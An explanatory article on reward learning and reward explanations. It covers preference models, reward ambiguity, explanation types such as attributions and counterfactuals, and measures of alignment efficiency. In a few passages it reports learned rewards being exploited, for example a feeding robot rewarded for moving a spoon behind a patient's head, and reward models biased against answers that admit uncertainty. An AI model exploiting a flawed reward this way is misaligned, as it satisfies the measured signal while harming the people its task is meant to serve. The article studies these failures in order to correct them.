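# Explanation types in reward learning and their efficiency for value alignment

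## Why a reward learned from data can miss what people want

Reward learning methods use human data to work out what a computer agent should aim for. The data may be recordings of people doing a task, or judgements about which of two attempts went better. The agent builds a reward function from this data. The function scores each situation or stretch of behaviour, and the agent acts to get the highest score it can. A reward explanation is information produced from that function to show a person what it rewards and why. Researchers study these explanations because a learned reward can fit all its data and still be wrong, and a person who sees how the agent scores a situation may be able to correct the error.

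People use reward learning when they cannot write the reward down themselves. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example. A good driver constantly balances several aims, but few drivers could say how much weight they give each one.

### States, policies and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function R. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. Its score is the sum of the rewards along it, though many versions discount later rewards (count them for less). A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score.

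Much of the theory assumes a linear reward:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ(s) lists the features, or measurable aspects, of state s, and w holds a weight for each feature, which sets how much that feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses such a reward for a simulated agent that crosses a grid containing lava. The weights are −1.0 for distance to the goal, −8.0 for standing on lava, −2.0 for standing next to lava and −0.05 for each step. If distance is measured in squares, a square two steps from the goal and next to lava has a reward of (−1.0 × 2) + (−8.0 × 0) + (−2.0 × 1) + (−0.05 × 1) = −4.05.

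Suppose the direct route crosses four squares, at distances 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the goal, and the middle two are next to the lava. Its total reward is −10.2. A detour that avoids the squares next to the lava crosses six squares, at distances 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and totals −13.3, so an agent with these weights takes the direct route. If the weight on adjacent lava were −4 instead of −2, the direct route would total −14.2 and the agent would take the detour.

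The linear form is less restrictive than it seems. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) point out in *Value Alignment Verification* that the features can be complicated nonlinear functions of the state, which a neural network can learn from raw observations.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour and rankings

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would account for observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for the case where the observed behaviour is optimal, and characterised the set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Abbeel and Ng treated the expert whose behaviour is observed as trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features.

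An optimal expert is hard to find, because people make mistakes and there are some tasks nobody does well. Learning from ranked trajectories only requires a person to say which of two attempts is better, even if both are poor. T-REX, the method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), learned rewards from such rankings. On two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the resulting policies performed significantly better than the trajectories the method had learned from.

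To get from rankings to a reward, the agent needs a model of how people rank. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) built into a Bayesian method in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. If R is the person's reward function, the probability that they rank trajectory τ₁ above trajectory τ₂ is

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ | R) = exp(βR(τ₁)) / (exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂)))

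where R(τ) is the total reward along τ, and β, which is zero or more, expresses confidence in the rankings. At β = 0 every ranking is a coin toss. As β grows, the person almost always picks the higher-scoring trajectory. The two lava routes above differ by 3.1 points, so with β = 1 the model gives a 96% chance that the person ranks the direct route first, and with β = 0.1 only 58%. The product of these probabilities over all the ranked pairs in a data set D is the likelihood, P(D | R). It measures how probable the whole set of rankings would be if R were the person's reward.

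Bayes' rule then gives P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R). The prior, P(R), is the plausibility of each reward function before any data arrive, and the posterior, P(R | D), is its plausibility afterwards. An agent that must act on a single reward function often uses the most probable one under the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward. The Bradley-Terry likelihood takes little computation. To test a candidate reward, the agent only has to add up scores along trajectories it already has, whereas earlier Bayesian methods had to solve for optimal behaviour under every candidate. In Atari games, Brown, Coleman and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from the posterior in five minutes on a laptop.

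Developers of language models use the same formula, with two responses to a prompt in place of two trajectories. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the basis of the most common objective for training reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses. The formula uses only the difference between two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt therefore leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so that amount cannot be determined from any number of comparisons.

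### Reward ambiguity

Several reward functions can fit the same data. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) defines the data-consistent set as all the reward functions that score the higher-ranked trajectory in each pair above the lower-ranked one. Reward ambiguity is the size of this set, measured as a count if the set is finite or as a volume if it is a continuous region.

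For linear rewards the set has a simple geometry, which Larian and colleagues use to compare kinds of feedback. Let Φ(τ) be the sum of the features along a trajectory. Each ranking τ₁ ≻ τ₂ requires w·(Φ(τ₁) − Φ(τ₂)) ≥ 0, which cuts the space of possible weights in two and discards one side. If a person ranks the direct lava route above the detour, the condition is −7w₁ + 2w₃ − 2w₄ ≥ 0, with w₁ for distance, w₃ for adjacent lava and w₄ for steps. The weight for standing on lava, w₂, does not appear because neither route enters the lava. The ranking is therefore compatible with both a reward function that heavily penalises entering lava and one that rewards it.

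Demonstrations can't rule out some odd reward functions. Brown, Schneider and colleagues observe that every policy is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, so that reward fits any behaviour. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, raise the same problem with a reward that gives every state and action an equal score. A strict ranking of two trajectories excludes the zero reward, which gives both the same total. If the trajectories are equally long, the ranking also excludes the equal-score reward, but many other rewards can still fit it.

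Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity about the reward can remain even with infinite data, because two reward functions may produce exactly the same demonstrations or rankings. They add that this ambiguity is harmless when all the candidates lead to the same outcome in use. For instance, doubling every weight changes no optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmful when candidates agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback from one environment can leave harmful ambiguity if the trajectories possible there never vary in some direction that matters in another environment. Kim and colleagues prove that the set of candidates must shrink when a new demonstrator spends enough time in states and actions that nobody had visited before,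 provided that the demonstrator's behaviour is close enough to optimal.

### The car that met dogs only with their owners

Mahmud and colleagues illustrate the problem with a self-driving car. In its training data the driver always stops when a pedestrian crosses the street with dogs. Dogs rarely walk alone, and the data contain no such case. The car could learn any of four reward functions:

- R1 ignores dogs and rewards stopping for pedestrians.
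- R2 rewards stopping for pedestrians with dogs.
- R3 rewards stopping for pedestrians or dogs, which is what people intend.
- R4 rewards stopping for every object, including leaves and plastic bags.

An invented example shows how all four can fit. Stopping always loses 1 point for the time it takes. Driving on scores the weighted sum of four features, each equal to 1 when present: a pedestrian, a dog, a pedestrian and a dog together, and a harmless object.

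| Reward | Weights (pedestrian, dog, both, object) | Pedestrian with dogs (in the data) | Dog alone | Pedestrian alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | −10, 0, 0, 0 | stops | drives on | stops | drives on |
| R2 | 0, 0, −10, 0 | stops | drives on | drives on | drives on |
| R3 (intended) | −10, −10, +10, 0 | stops | stops | stops | drives on |
| R4 | −10, −10, +10, −10 | stops | stops | stops | stops |

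(The +10 in R3 and R4 keeps the penalty at 10 when pedestrian and dog appear together, where it would otherwise be 20.)

The data cover only one situation, in which driving on scores −10 and stopping scores −1 under all four functions. Because the gap is always nine points, all four have the same Bradley-Terry likelihood, and the posterior ranks them just as the prior did. A thousand more recordings of owners walking their dogs would not change this ranking. Any other weights for pedestrian, dog and both that sum to −10 would fit equally well, whatever the weight on harmless objects.

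Some of these mistakes are worse than others. A car using R4 brakes for litter, which is a nuisance and perhaps a hazard to the traffic behind. Under R1 it may hit a dog, and under R2, taken literally, it has no reason to stop for a person walking alone. Recordings of lone pedestrians would be the easiest to add, since they are common on city streets, but they would eliminate only R2. To isolate R3, the data must include a dog alone, which eliminates R1 and R2, and an object such as a bag, which eliminates R4. Somebody would have to think of both cases beforehand. Mahmud and colleagues argue that this is often infeasible and that some situations are too risky to demonstrate. In their experiments, adding trajectories from the same source eventually stopped improving accuracy. Their workshop paper, *REVEALE* (2023), uses the same car example with expert demonstrations instead of ranked trajectories,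 and the same four functions still fit the data.

### The same failure in trained systems

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the fact that a comparison conveys at most one bit of information. If a person cares about size, but every comparison is between a large red box and a small blue one, a reward model can get every training pair right using only colour. It may then favour a small red box over a large blue one.

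In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) compared robots trained on learned rewards with robots trained on the true reward. They learned reward functions for three simulated robot tasks from 52,326 comparisons each, with labels computed from the known true reward. For a robot that feeds a patient, the learned reward ranked 97.6% of unseen test pairs correctly, but the robot trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 99% for one trained on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, the learned reward ranked 92.8% of test pairs correctly, but the success rate was 1.3%, against 97% with the true reward.

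In the feeding case, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recorded trajectories, so the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position decreased together. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, which keeps decreasing after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot received more reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. The learned reward gave this failing policy 277 points and the good one 124, so poor optimisation does not explain the result. The accuracy test did not reveal the fault because its pairs came from the same source as the training pairs.

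Language models have a related problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. When the correct answer to a question opened with an expression of uncertainty, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Ambiguity may be only part of the cause. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that human labellers sometimes reward confidence even in a wrong answer. A reward model that copies this preference has learned its data correctly. Tien and colleagues could rule out this cause in their main experiment because they generated the labels themselves.

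### What "value alignment" means here

In this line of work, value alignment has a narrow meaning: the reward the agent has learned matches the intended reward, which would express what the person wants. This match depends more on the agent's behaviour than on the exact reward values. Brown, Schneider and colleagues define a robot as exactly aligned with a person if its policy is optimal under that person's reward function, and approximately aligned if, from every state, the policy falls short of the optimum by no more than a set amount. Many researchers use the term more broadly. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found diverse and often shallow definitions. They propose treating alignment as an ongoing process between people and agents that puts abstract values into practice in changing contexts and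 balances the conflicting demands of different groups. That process includes deciding which values an agent should serve. The narrow meaning assumes this decision has already been made, as in the car example, where someone has already decided that dogs matter and plastic bags do not.

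## What an agent can explain about its reward, and how that can improve it

A person who watches the self-driving car of the previous section stop for an owner with dogs cannot tell which of the four reward functions it has learned. An explanation of the reward can help. Mahmud and colleagues define an explanation as the output of a function X, which takes a state s and a reward function R:

e = X(s, R)

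In REVEALE, a system by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, the explanation e consists of the reward at s and a number for each feature's influence there. Their paper *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024) gives the example of a car that learned R2, the reward for stopping only when pedestrians and dogs appear together. When a person asks about a dog with its owner, the car returns a reward of −0.1 and influences of 0.5 for the combination, 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dog and 0.1 for objects. The low number for the dog suggests that the car may not stop for a dog alone. The person can therefore ask about a situation in the data and discover an error about one that is missing.

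Other kinds of explanation need different inputs. A list of all the weights needs no particular state. A demonstration needs a model of the environment, because the agent must work out what behaviour the reward leads to. An explanation by training examples needs the training data.

### Rewards, actions and policies

Most research on explaining reinforcement learning has concerned what agents do. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action, and has no separate category for the reward function.

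Explaining an action differs from explaining a reward, because an action also depends on what the agent expects to happen next. A car may brake near a dog because its reward penalises hitting dogs, or because it predicts that the owner will step into the road. If the prediction is wrong, correcting the reward will not help. Describing the policy does not identify the reward either, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. The two kinds of explanation overlap, though, since an agent can show its behaviour to reveal its reward.

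When people explain their own preferences, they give the agent feedback, whereas an agent's explanation of its reward informs the person. In *Tell me why* (2024), people give the agent preferences together with explanations of individual steps. Mahmud and colleagues draw the same contrast with earlier work by Basu and colleagues (2018), in which a person names the feature that decided their choice between two trajectories. Such feedback can improve a reward, but it does not show the person what the agent has already learned.

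### Explanations through features and through behaviour

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) divides reward explanations into two groups. Feature-space explanations present the features and their weights, while policy-space explanations present behaviour from which the person works out what the agent values.

The most direct feature-space explanation lists every feature with its weight. It is complete, but a person may struggle with a long list, and the features of a neural network may mean nothing to them. Even someone who understands every weight may not be able to predict the agent's behaviour. In the lava grid from the previous section, for example, the agent's route is hard to predict without adding up the scores. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) addresses complexity by converting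 the reward function into a simpler, equivalent one before displaying it.

A shorter explanation shows only some of the features, and the omitted ones can matter. If the car displays only its weights for pedestrians and dogs, the intended reward R3 looks the same as R4, under which the car also brakes for litter.

Abstractions shorten the list by combining features. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2023) describes them as hand-crafted groupings of related features. For the car, a single feature, "a person or a dog in the road", with a weight of −10 replaces three weights and reproduces R3 exactly. A broader label such as "a living creature in the road" would suggest that the car also stops for cats, which it has learned nothing about. Sanneman and Shah planned to choose the concepts in advance and fit their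 weights by regression, so an abstraction of a more complicated reward may only approximate it.

The simplest policy-space explanation is a demonstrated trajectory. The agent can show the best trajectory under its reward, the worst one, or the most legible one, from which an observer can most confidently infer its goal. A policy summary instead collects short clips from selected states. One common rule picks the states where the best and worst actions differ most in future reward. Under R3, stopping beats driving on by nine points when a pedestrian or a dog is ahead, but driving on beats stopping by only one point when the obstacle is a plastic bag, so a short summary would probably leave out the bag.

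Reward decomposition splits the expected future reward of each action into components, such as one per feature. A person can then see, for example, that a car stops because the penalty for endangering a dog outweighs the lost time.

Sanneman and Shah expected feature-space explanations to work better when the reward and the environment are simple, and policy-space explanations to work better when they are complex.

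### Attributions, counterfactuals, training data and words

Their division leaves out several kinds of explanation that later work on learned rewards relies on. Feature attributions, which REVEALE uses, describe each feature's influence at one state. They resemble a list of weights, but they also apply to a neural network that has no single weight per feature.

Counterfactual explanations pair a case with a changed version of it. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) gives the example of a car that drives straight and receives a reward of 4. If it had swerved towards the other lane from the same starting point, it would have received 2. A user can guess from this pair that the reward function penalises swerving, but can't tell from one pair whether the lower reward is due to the swerve itself or the closeness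 to the other lane.

An explanation can also point to the training data behind a score. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models that give unsatisfactory responses despite training on human preferences. The method represents each training comparison by the difference in features between the preferred and the rejected response. Training pushes the reward model to score these differences highly, so a new response whose features match a weighted average of them should also score highly. To explain a response, the algorithm starts with the closest comparison and adds others until a weighted average of them matches the response. If no average of the training data matches exactly, the algorithm explains the nearest point that one does match.

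*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates how each human label affects a reward model's errors on a separate set of comparisons. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The method's findings depend on which comparisons are in the separate set. For instance, a set in which the better responses are all concise exposes labels from people who favoured length for its own sake. Human annotators checked 100 comparisons that the method had flagged in a public data set and judged 47 to be mislabelled.

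Statements in words are the least restricted kind of explanation. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe what a reward model rewards in the higher-scoring of two responses. They then test each description by editing the responses. If the description is right, adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower that score.

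### Local or global, absolute or contrastive

Each kind of explanation can also be classified as local or global, and as absolute or contrastive. A local explanation concerns one state, trajectory or comparison, while a global one concerns the whole reward function. An absolute explanation accounts for a single score or rule, while a contrastive one accounts for the difference between two cases. The table expresses the intended reward R3 as each kind of explanation, using the invented weights from the previous section. The last two columns give only the usual form, because many kinds allow others. For example, a trajectory becomes contrastive when the agent shows its best and worst attempts side by side.

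| Kind | The intended reward in this form | Scope | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Driving on: pedestrian −10, dog −10, both +10, object 0. Stopping: −1. | Global | Absolute |
| Feature subset | Driving on: pedestrian −10, dog −10. | Global | Absolute |
| Abstraction | Driving on with a person or a dog in the road: −10. | Global | Absolute |
| Demonstrated trajectory | A clip of the car stopping for a lone dog. | Local | Absolute |
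| Policy summary | Clips of the car stopping for a pedestrian, for a dog and for both. | Global | Absolute |
| Decomposed reward | Lone dog ahead. Driving on: dog −10, time 0. Stopping: dog 0, time −1. | Local | Contrastive |
| Feature attribution | Pedestrian with a dog ahead. Driving on scores −10. Influences: pedestrian −10, dog −10, both +10, object 0. | Local | Absolute |
| Counterfactual | Driving on past a lone dog scores −10. With a plastic bag instead, it would score 0. | Local | Contrastive |
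| Influential training data | The recordings with the most influence on the −10 for a lone dog all show dogs with their owners. | Local | Absolute |
| Words | "Stop for people and for dogs, but not for litter." | Global | Absolute |

The attribution in the table repeats the full weights because it is a gradient explanation, and a linear reward has the same gradient at every state. In a neural network the gradient can change between states, so an attribution at one state may be a poor guide to others. The row on training data would show that the evidence lacks any recording of a dog alone.

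Researchers can build a global explanation from many local ones. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024), Jiang, Bewley and colleagues alter responses along 15 attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and record which changes reverse the reward model's preference. They call a change that reverses the preference a counterfactual and one that does not a semifactual. By counting both over many comparisons, they estimate how sensitive the model is to each attribute. Contrastive explanations suit language reward models because individual scores have no clear meaning outside a comparison.

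Absolute and contrastive explanations can also work in sequence. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) uses saliency maps to suggest hypotheses about what a reward function responds to, then tests them with hand-made counterfactual inputs. These inputs take longer to construct but give more detailed information.

### Approving or rejecting an explanation

An explanation changes the reward only when someone acts on it, most simply by approving or rejecting it. In REVEALE, a tester chooses some test states and judges the agent's explanation at each one. A reward function belongs to the explanation-consistent set if the tester would approve its explanations at every test state. The agent looks for a reward function in this set that also fits the original rankings.

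Suppose the car has learned R1, which ignores dogs. At the state with an owner and dogs, its gradient explanation gives −10 for the pedestrian and 0 for everything else. A tester who wants the car to stop for dogs rejects this, which eliminates R1 but leaves R2, R3 and R4. Approval can eliminate more functions. If the tester approves R3's attributions, only R3 remains, because none of the other three functions produces the same numbers. REVEALE therefore stores an approved explanation as if the tester had supplied it. This is reasonable only if the tester checked every number, because someone who looked only at the dog's weight would also have approved R4.

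The verification tests of Brown, Schneider and colleagues check a robot's reward weights, values or trajectory rankings against a person's. The tests are meant only to help people reject faulty agents before they are used. Mahmud and colleagues note that such tests can detect a misaligned reward but cannot correct it.

### Correcting or ranking explanations

After rejecting an explanation, the tester can also give the agent exact or ranked feedback to learn from. With exact feedback, the tester supplies the explanation that the intended reward would produce, and the agent keeps only reward functions that produce the same one. Such explanations are hard to collect outside simple tasks. With ranked feedback, the agent draws another candidate reward function from its posterior and shows the explanations from both candidates, and the tester picks the better one. The agent then keeps the reward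 functions whose explanations are closer to the chosen explanation than to the other.

If C is the set of all these conditions and D the original trajectory rankings, the new posterior is

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) P(D | R) P(R)

For linear rewards, P(C | R) is zero if R violates any condition and is the same positive number for every R that meets them all. So the explanations rule out some candidates and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

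In the car example, suppose the tester prefers R3's attributions to R1's. R2's attributions are closer to R1's (a straight-line distance of 14.1) than to R3's (24.5), so this one ranking eliminates both R1 and R2. R4 remains because its attributions are closer to R3's (10) than to R1's (17.3). Exact feedback of −10, −10, +10 and 0 would have eliminated R4 too. Neither the ranking nor the exact feedback requires a recording of a lone dog. Eliminating R2 without showing the tester its explanation is efficient if similar attributions indicate similar rewards, but otherwise it risks discarding a correct reward.

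Explanations of language reward models can also lead to new training data, though less directly. He et al. select statements from the explanations that describe behaviour seemingly unrelated to the quality of a response. In pairs of responses that people have already compared, they rewrite the rejected response to show that behaviour and leave the preferred one unchanged. If the reward model favoured long lists, for example, they would add a long list to the rejected response and still label it as the worse answer. Training on such pairs should make the reward model rely less on that behaviour.

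Liu and colleagues instead remove the influence of existing data. They train the reward model to assign lower probability to the comparisons that led to an unsatisfactory response, then adjust the language model to the revised reward. Their method is meant for misleading data, so it would not help the car, whose recordings were correct but incomplete.

### Teaching differently after an explanation

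A person can also respond to an explanation by giving better demonstrations or labels. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a robot learning to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright in every demonstration but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the distance, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. In the paper's model, the effect of each feature on the demonstrations depends on its weight multiplied by the attention the person paid to it. When attention is close to zero, any weight fits the demonstrations equally well.

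Their robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation in simulated trajectories, some optimising the feature and others ignoring it. A language model helps restrict the search to features likely to matter for the task. The robot then presents a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and the person demonstrates the task again with the laptop in mind. The person probably cares about the distance if it is now consistent, but probably does not if it still varies. The learning algorithm gives the new demonstrations more weight on the features that the first ones neglected.

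This method looks for features that vary too much, so it probably would not have found the car's problem. A feature that stayed constant across the recordings, like the presence of dogs, would look like one the driver had paid full attention to.

Labellers can adjust in a similar way. Min and colleagues simulate a non-expert who changes their labelling criteria after seeing which of their labels increase the reward model's errors on an expert's comparisons. In both cases the reward changes only through the new demonstrations or labels, whereas REVEALE uses the judgement of the explanation directly as evidence about the reward.

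### Transparent value alignment

Sanneman and Shah's 2021 paper explains why an agent should show its reward while it is still learning. A person and an agent work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person would teach best by choosing actions that address the agent's current mistakes, but this requires keeping track of what the agent believes, which may be difficult or impossible from its behaviour alone. An explanation of the learned reward tells them this directly.

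Sanneman and Shah (2023) named the proposal in *Transparent Value Alignment*, and Sanneman (2023) developed it in a doctoral thesis with the same main title. In the process the thesis describes, a person provides evidence, and the agent infers a reward from it and explains the result. The person uses the explanation to infer what the agent has understood and to choose what evidence to provide next. Because the agent may misread a demonstration and the person may misread an explanation, Sanneman includes the person's need for information and mental workload in the design of the system. Sanneman also reports a trade-off between giving people complete information about the reward and keeping their workload low.

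*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) also argues that teammates must both listen and express themselves, and that a robot that fails at either can undermine the group's performance. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) calls this exchange "closing the loop". When the robot communicates what it has learned, the teacher understands it more accurately, and the two can then adapt to each other.

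Transparent value alignment is a general framework that does not prescribe a kind of explanation or a rule for updating the reward. Wehner and colleagues present their counterfactual trajectories as a tool for the step in which the agent explains itself. The coffee-cup robot covers the whole exchange, since its explanation changes what the person demonstrates next. REVEALE requires less work from the person, who can rank two explanations without planning further teaching. Mahmud and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to a critic that judges both the agent's behaviour and its explanation, and this critic can be an automated function. An automated critic could save human effort, but its designers would first have to give it a way to recognise the right explanation, which requires some of the knowledge about the intended reward that the agent lacks.

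## How the efficiency of an explanation is measured

Approving an explanation, ranking two explanations and writing out the correct one take different amounts of work, and they improve the reward by different amounts. Efficiency puts the two together:

efficiency = gain in alignment / human input

Neither the gain from an explanation nor the human input it requires has a standard unit. Researchers can measure the gain by how many wrong reward functions the feedback eliminates or by how much the agent's behaviour improves. They can measure the input in answers, bits, minutes or mental effort. The gain also needs a baseline, because people could put the same effort into something else, such as ranking more trajectories. In the experiments by Mahmud and colleagues, additional trajectories stopped improving accuracy after 128 for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks, so any gain from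 explanations after that is more than further trajectories would have brought.

### Measuring the gain

One measure of the gain from feedback is how much ambiguity it removes. If feedback shrinks the set of reward functions that fit the evidence from size N₀ to N₁, the gain is log₂(N₀/N₁) bits. Halving the set gives one bit, whatever its original size. Mahmud and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, ranking a random pair of gradient explanations halves the set on average.

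This measure does not require knowledge of the intended reward, but it treats all errors alike. Eliminating R4, under which the car brakes for litter, counts as much as eliminating R1, under which it may hit a dog. The measured gain also rises when a tester mistakenly eliminates the intended reward.

Ranking accuracy is the share of trajectory pairs that the learned reward puts in the right order. The pairs need to come from new situations. The test pairs for the feeding robot described earlier resembled its training data, so high accuracy hid a serious fault. Mahmud and colleagues tested accuracy on 2,000 pairs from environments with different starting positions and locations for the risky areas.

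Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a score between −1 and 1, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking that a reward function produces:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y₀ counts those that tie only in the person's ranking. In the paper's example, a car's reward function gives 10 points for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A gamble with a 90% chance of safe driving and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected score of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The rankings agree on the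 other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The coefficient requires only rankings, so researchers can use it with real people who cannot write down their intended reward.

Return measures how well a policy trained on the learned reward behaves. Researchers run the policy in test environments and add up the points it earns under the intended reward. Regret is the difference between the best possible return and this total. The worst-case return is the lowest return across the tests, and it can reveal dangerous behaviour that is hard to see in an average.

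These measures can give conflicting results for the same explanations. Mahmud and colleagues report that every kind of explanation they tried improved ranking accuracy over learning from trajectories alone. But in DogWalk, their simulation of the car and the dogs, policies based on saliency maps had an average return of −15.6, compared with −4.19 without explanations. A saliency map gives the size of each feature's influence but not its sign, so it can show that dogs matter without showing whether the car should stop for them. In CoinRush, a game of collecting coins and avoiding enemies, ranked feedback on saliency maps gave a slightly higher average return than exact feedback (28.57 against 28.34) but a lower worst case (17.0 against 17.7).

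### Comparing reward functions directly

Training a policy for every learned reward is slow, so researchers sometimes compare the learned weights with the intended ones. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, treated as vectors. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, show how little this can reveal about behaviour. In their example, a robot must balance the length of its path against jerky movement, and the person gives both a weight of 0.5. Estimate A has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and estimate B has 0.6 and 0.4. Both have a cosine of 0.98 with the person's weights, but they lead to different paths:

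| Task | Best possible reward | Reward with estimate A | Reward with estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First goal location | −5.84 | −5.92 | −6.36 |
| Second goal location | −3.39 | −3.56 | −3.39 |

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that even a cosine very close to 1 between the learned and true reward weights does not limit how much reward the robot can lose. In their experiments on three robot tasks, the correlation between this cosine and the reward collected (the return) averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. Return is also an imperfect measure, because a good result in one environment may not carry over to another. The correlation between returns in the two environments averaged 0.44 and 0.48 in two of the tasks and 0.80 in the third.

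A fair comparison must also ignore differences that do not affect behaviour. One is scale, as when every weight doubles. Another is shaping, which developers use to speed up learning by adding bonuses and penalties that cancel out. On the lava grid, suppose the agent gains 5 extra points for each step towards the goal and loses 5 for each step away. The direct route has three steps towards the goal, so it gains 15 points. The detour has four steps towards the goal and one away, so it also gains 15. Shaping has changed almost every individual reward but kept the gap between the routes the same. In general, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a distance should treat reward functions that differ only in this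 way as equivalent, because they have the same optimal policies.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance with this property, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC first converts each reward function into a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, which does not depend on their scale, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exact opposites. In the paper's experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted the return of policies trained on the learned reward, even in unseen environments.

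*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that computing EPIC's standard form requires scoring situations outside the training data, where a learned reward may be inaccurate. The 2020 paper proves that the EPIC distance limits the regret of optimal policies, but *STARC* (2023) sets a stricter requirement, which covers any pair of policies and measures the loss relative to the range between the worst and best returns. It proves that no metric of EPIC's type meets this requirement and proposes a family of distances that do.

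To measure alignment with regret, the cosine or either of the two distances, researchers need to know the intended reward. They therefore use these measures mostly in simulations, where they have chosen that reward themselves.

### Measuring the human input

The simplest way to measure human input is to count answers. Researchers can fix the number of answers and compare the gains, or fix the gain and count the answers needed to reach it. Mahmud and colleagues fix the number of answers. They found that accuracy levelled off after 64 ranked pairs of explanations for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks, and they used those numbers in their later comparisons. Brown, Schneider and colleagues fix the gain in their verification tests, which aim to establish with few questions whether a robot is aligned. Counting answers is easy, but it treats a single click as the same amount of effort as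 a full list of numbers.

Bits measure how much the person has to specify. Choosing between two explanations takes one bit. If each of the four influences in the car's attribution could be −10, 0 or +10, there would be 81 possible attributions, and specifying one would take log₂ 81 ≈ 6.3 bits. An answer can remove at most as many bits of ambiguity as the person puts in, and it may remove far fewer if much of the input is redundant.

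Time includes both reading the explanation and answering. It is easy to record, but a short task can still be exhausting. Many studies therefore also measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. Its six questions cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. Studies use different scales and sometimes add questions, so their scores are not directly comparable.

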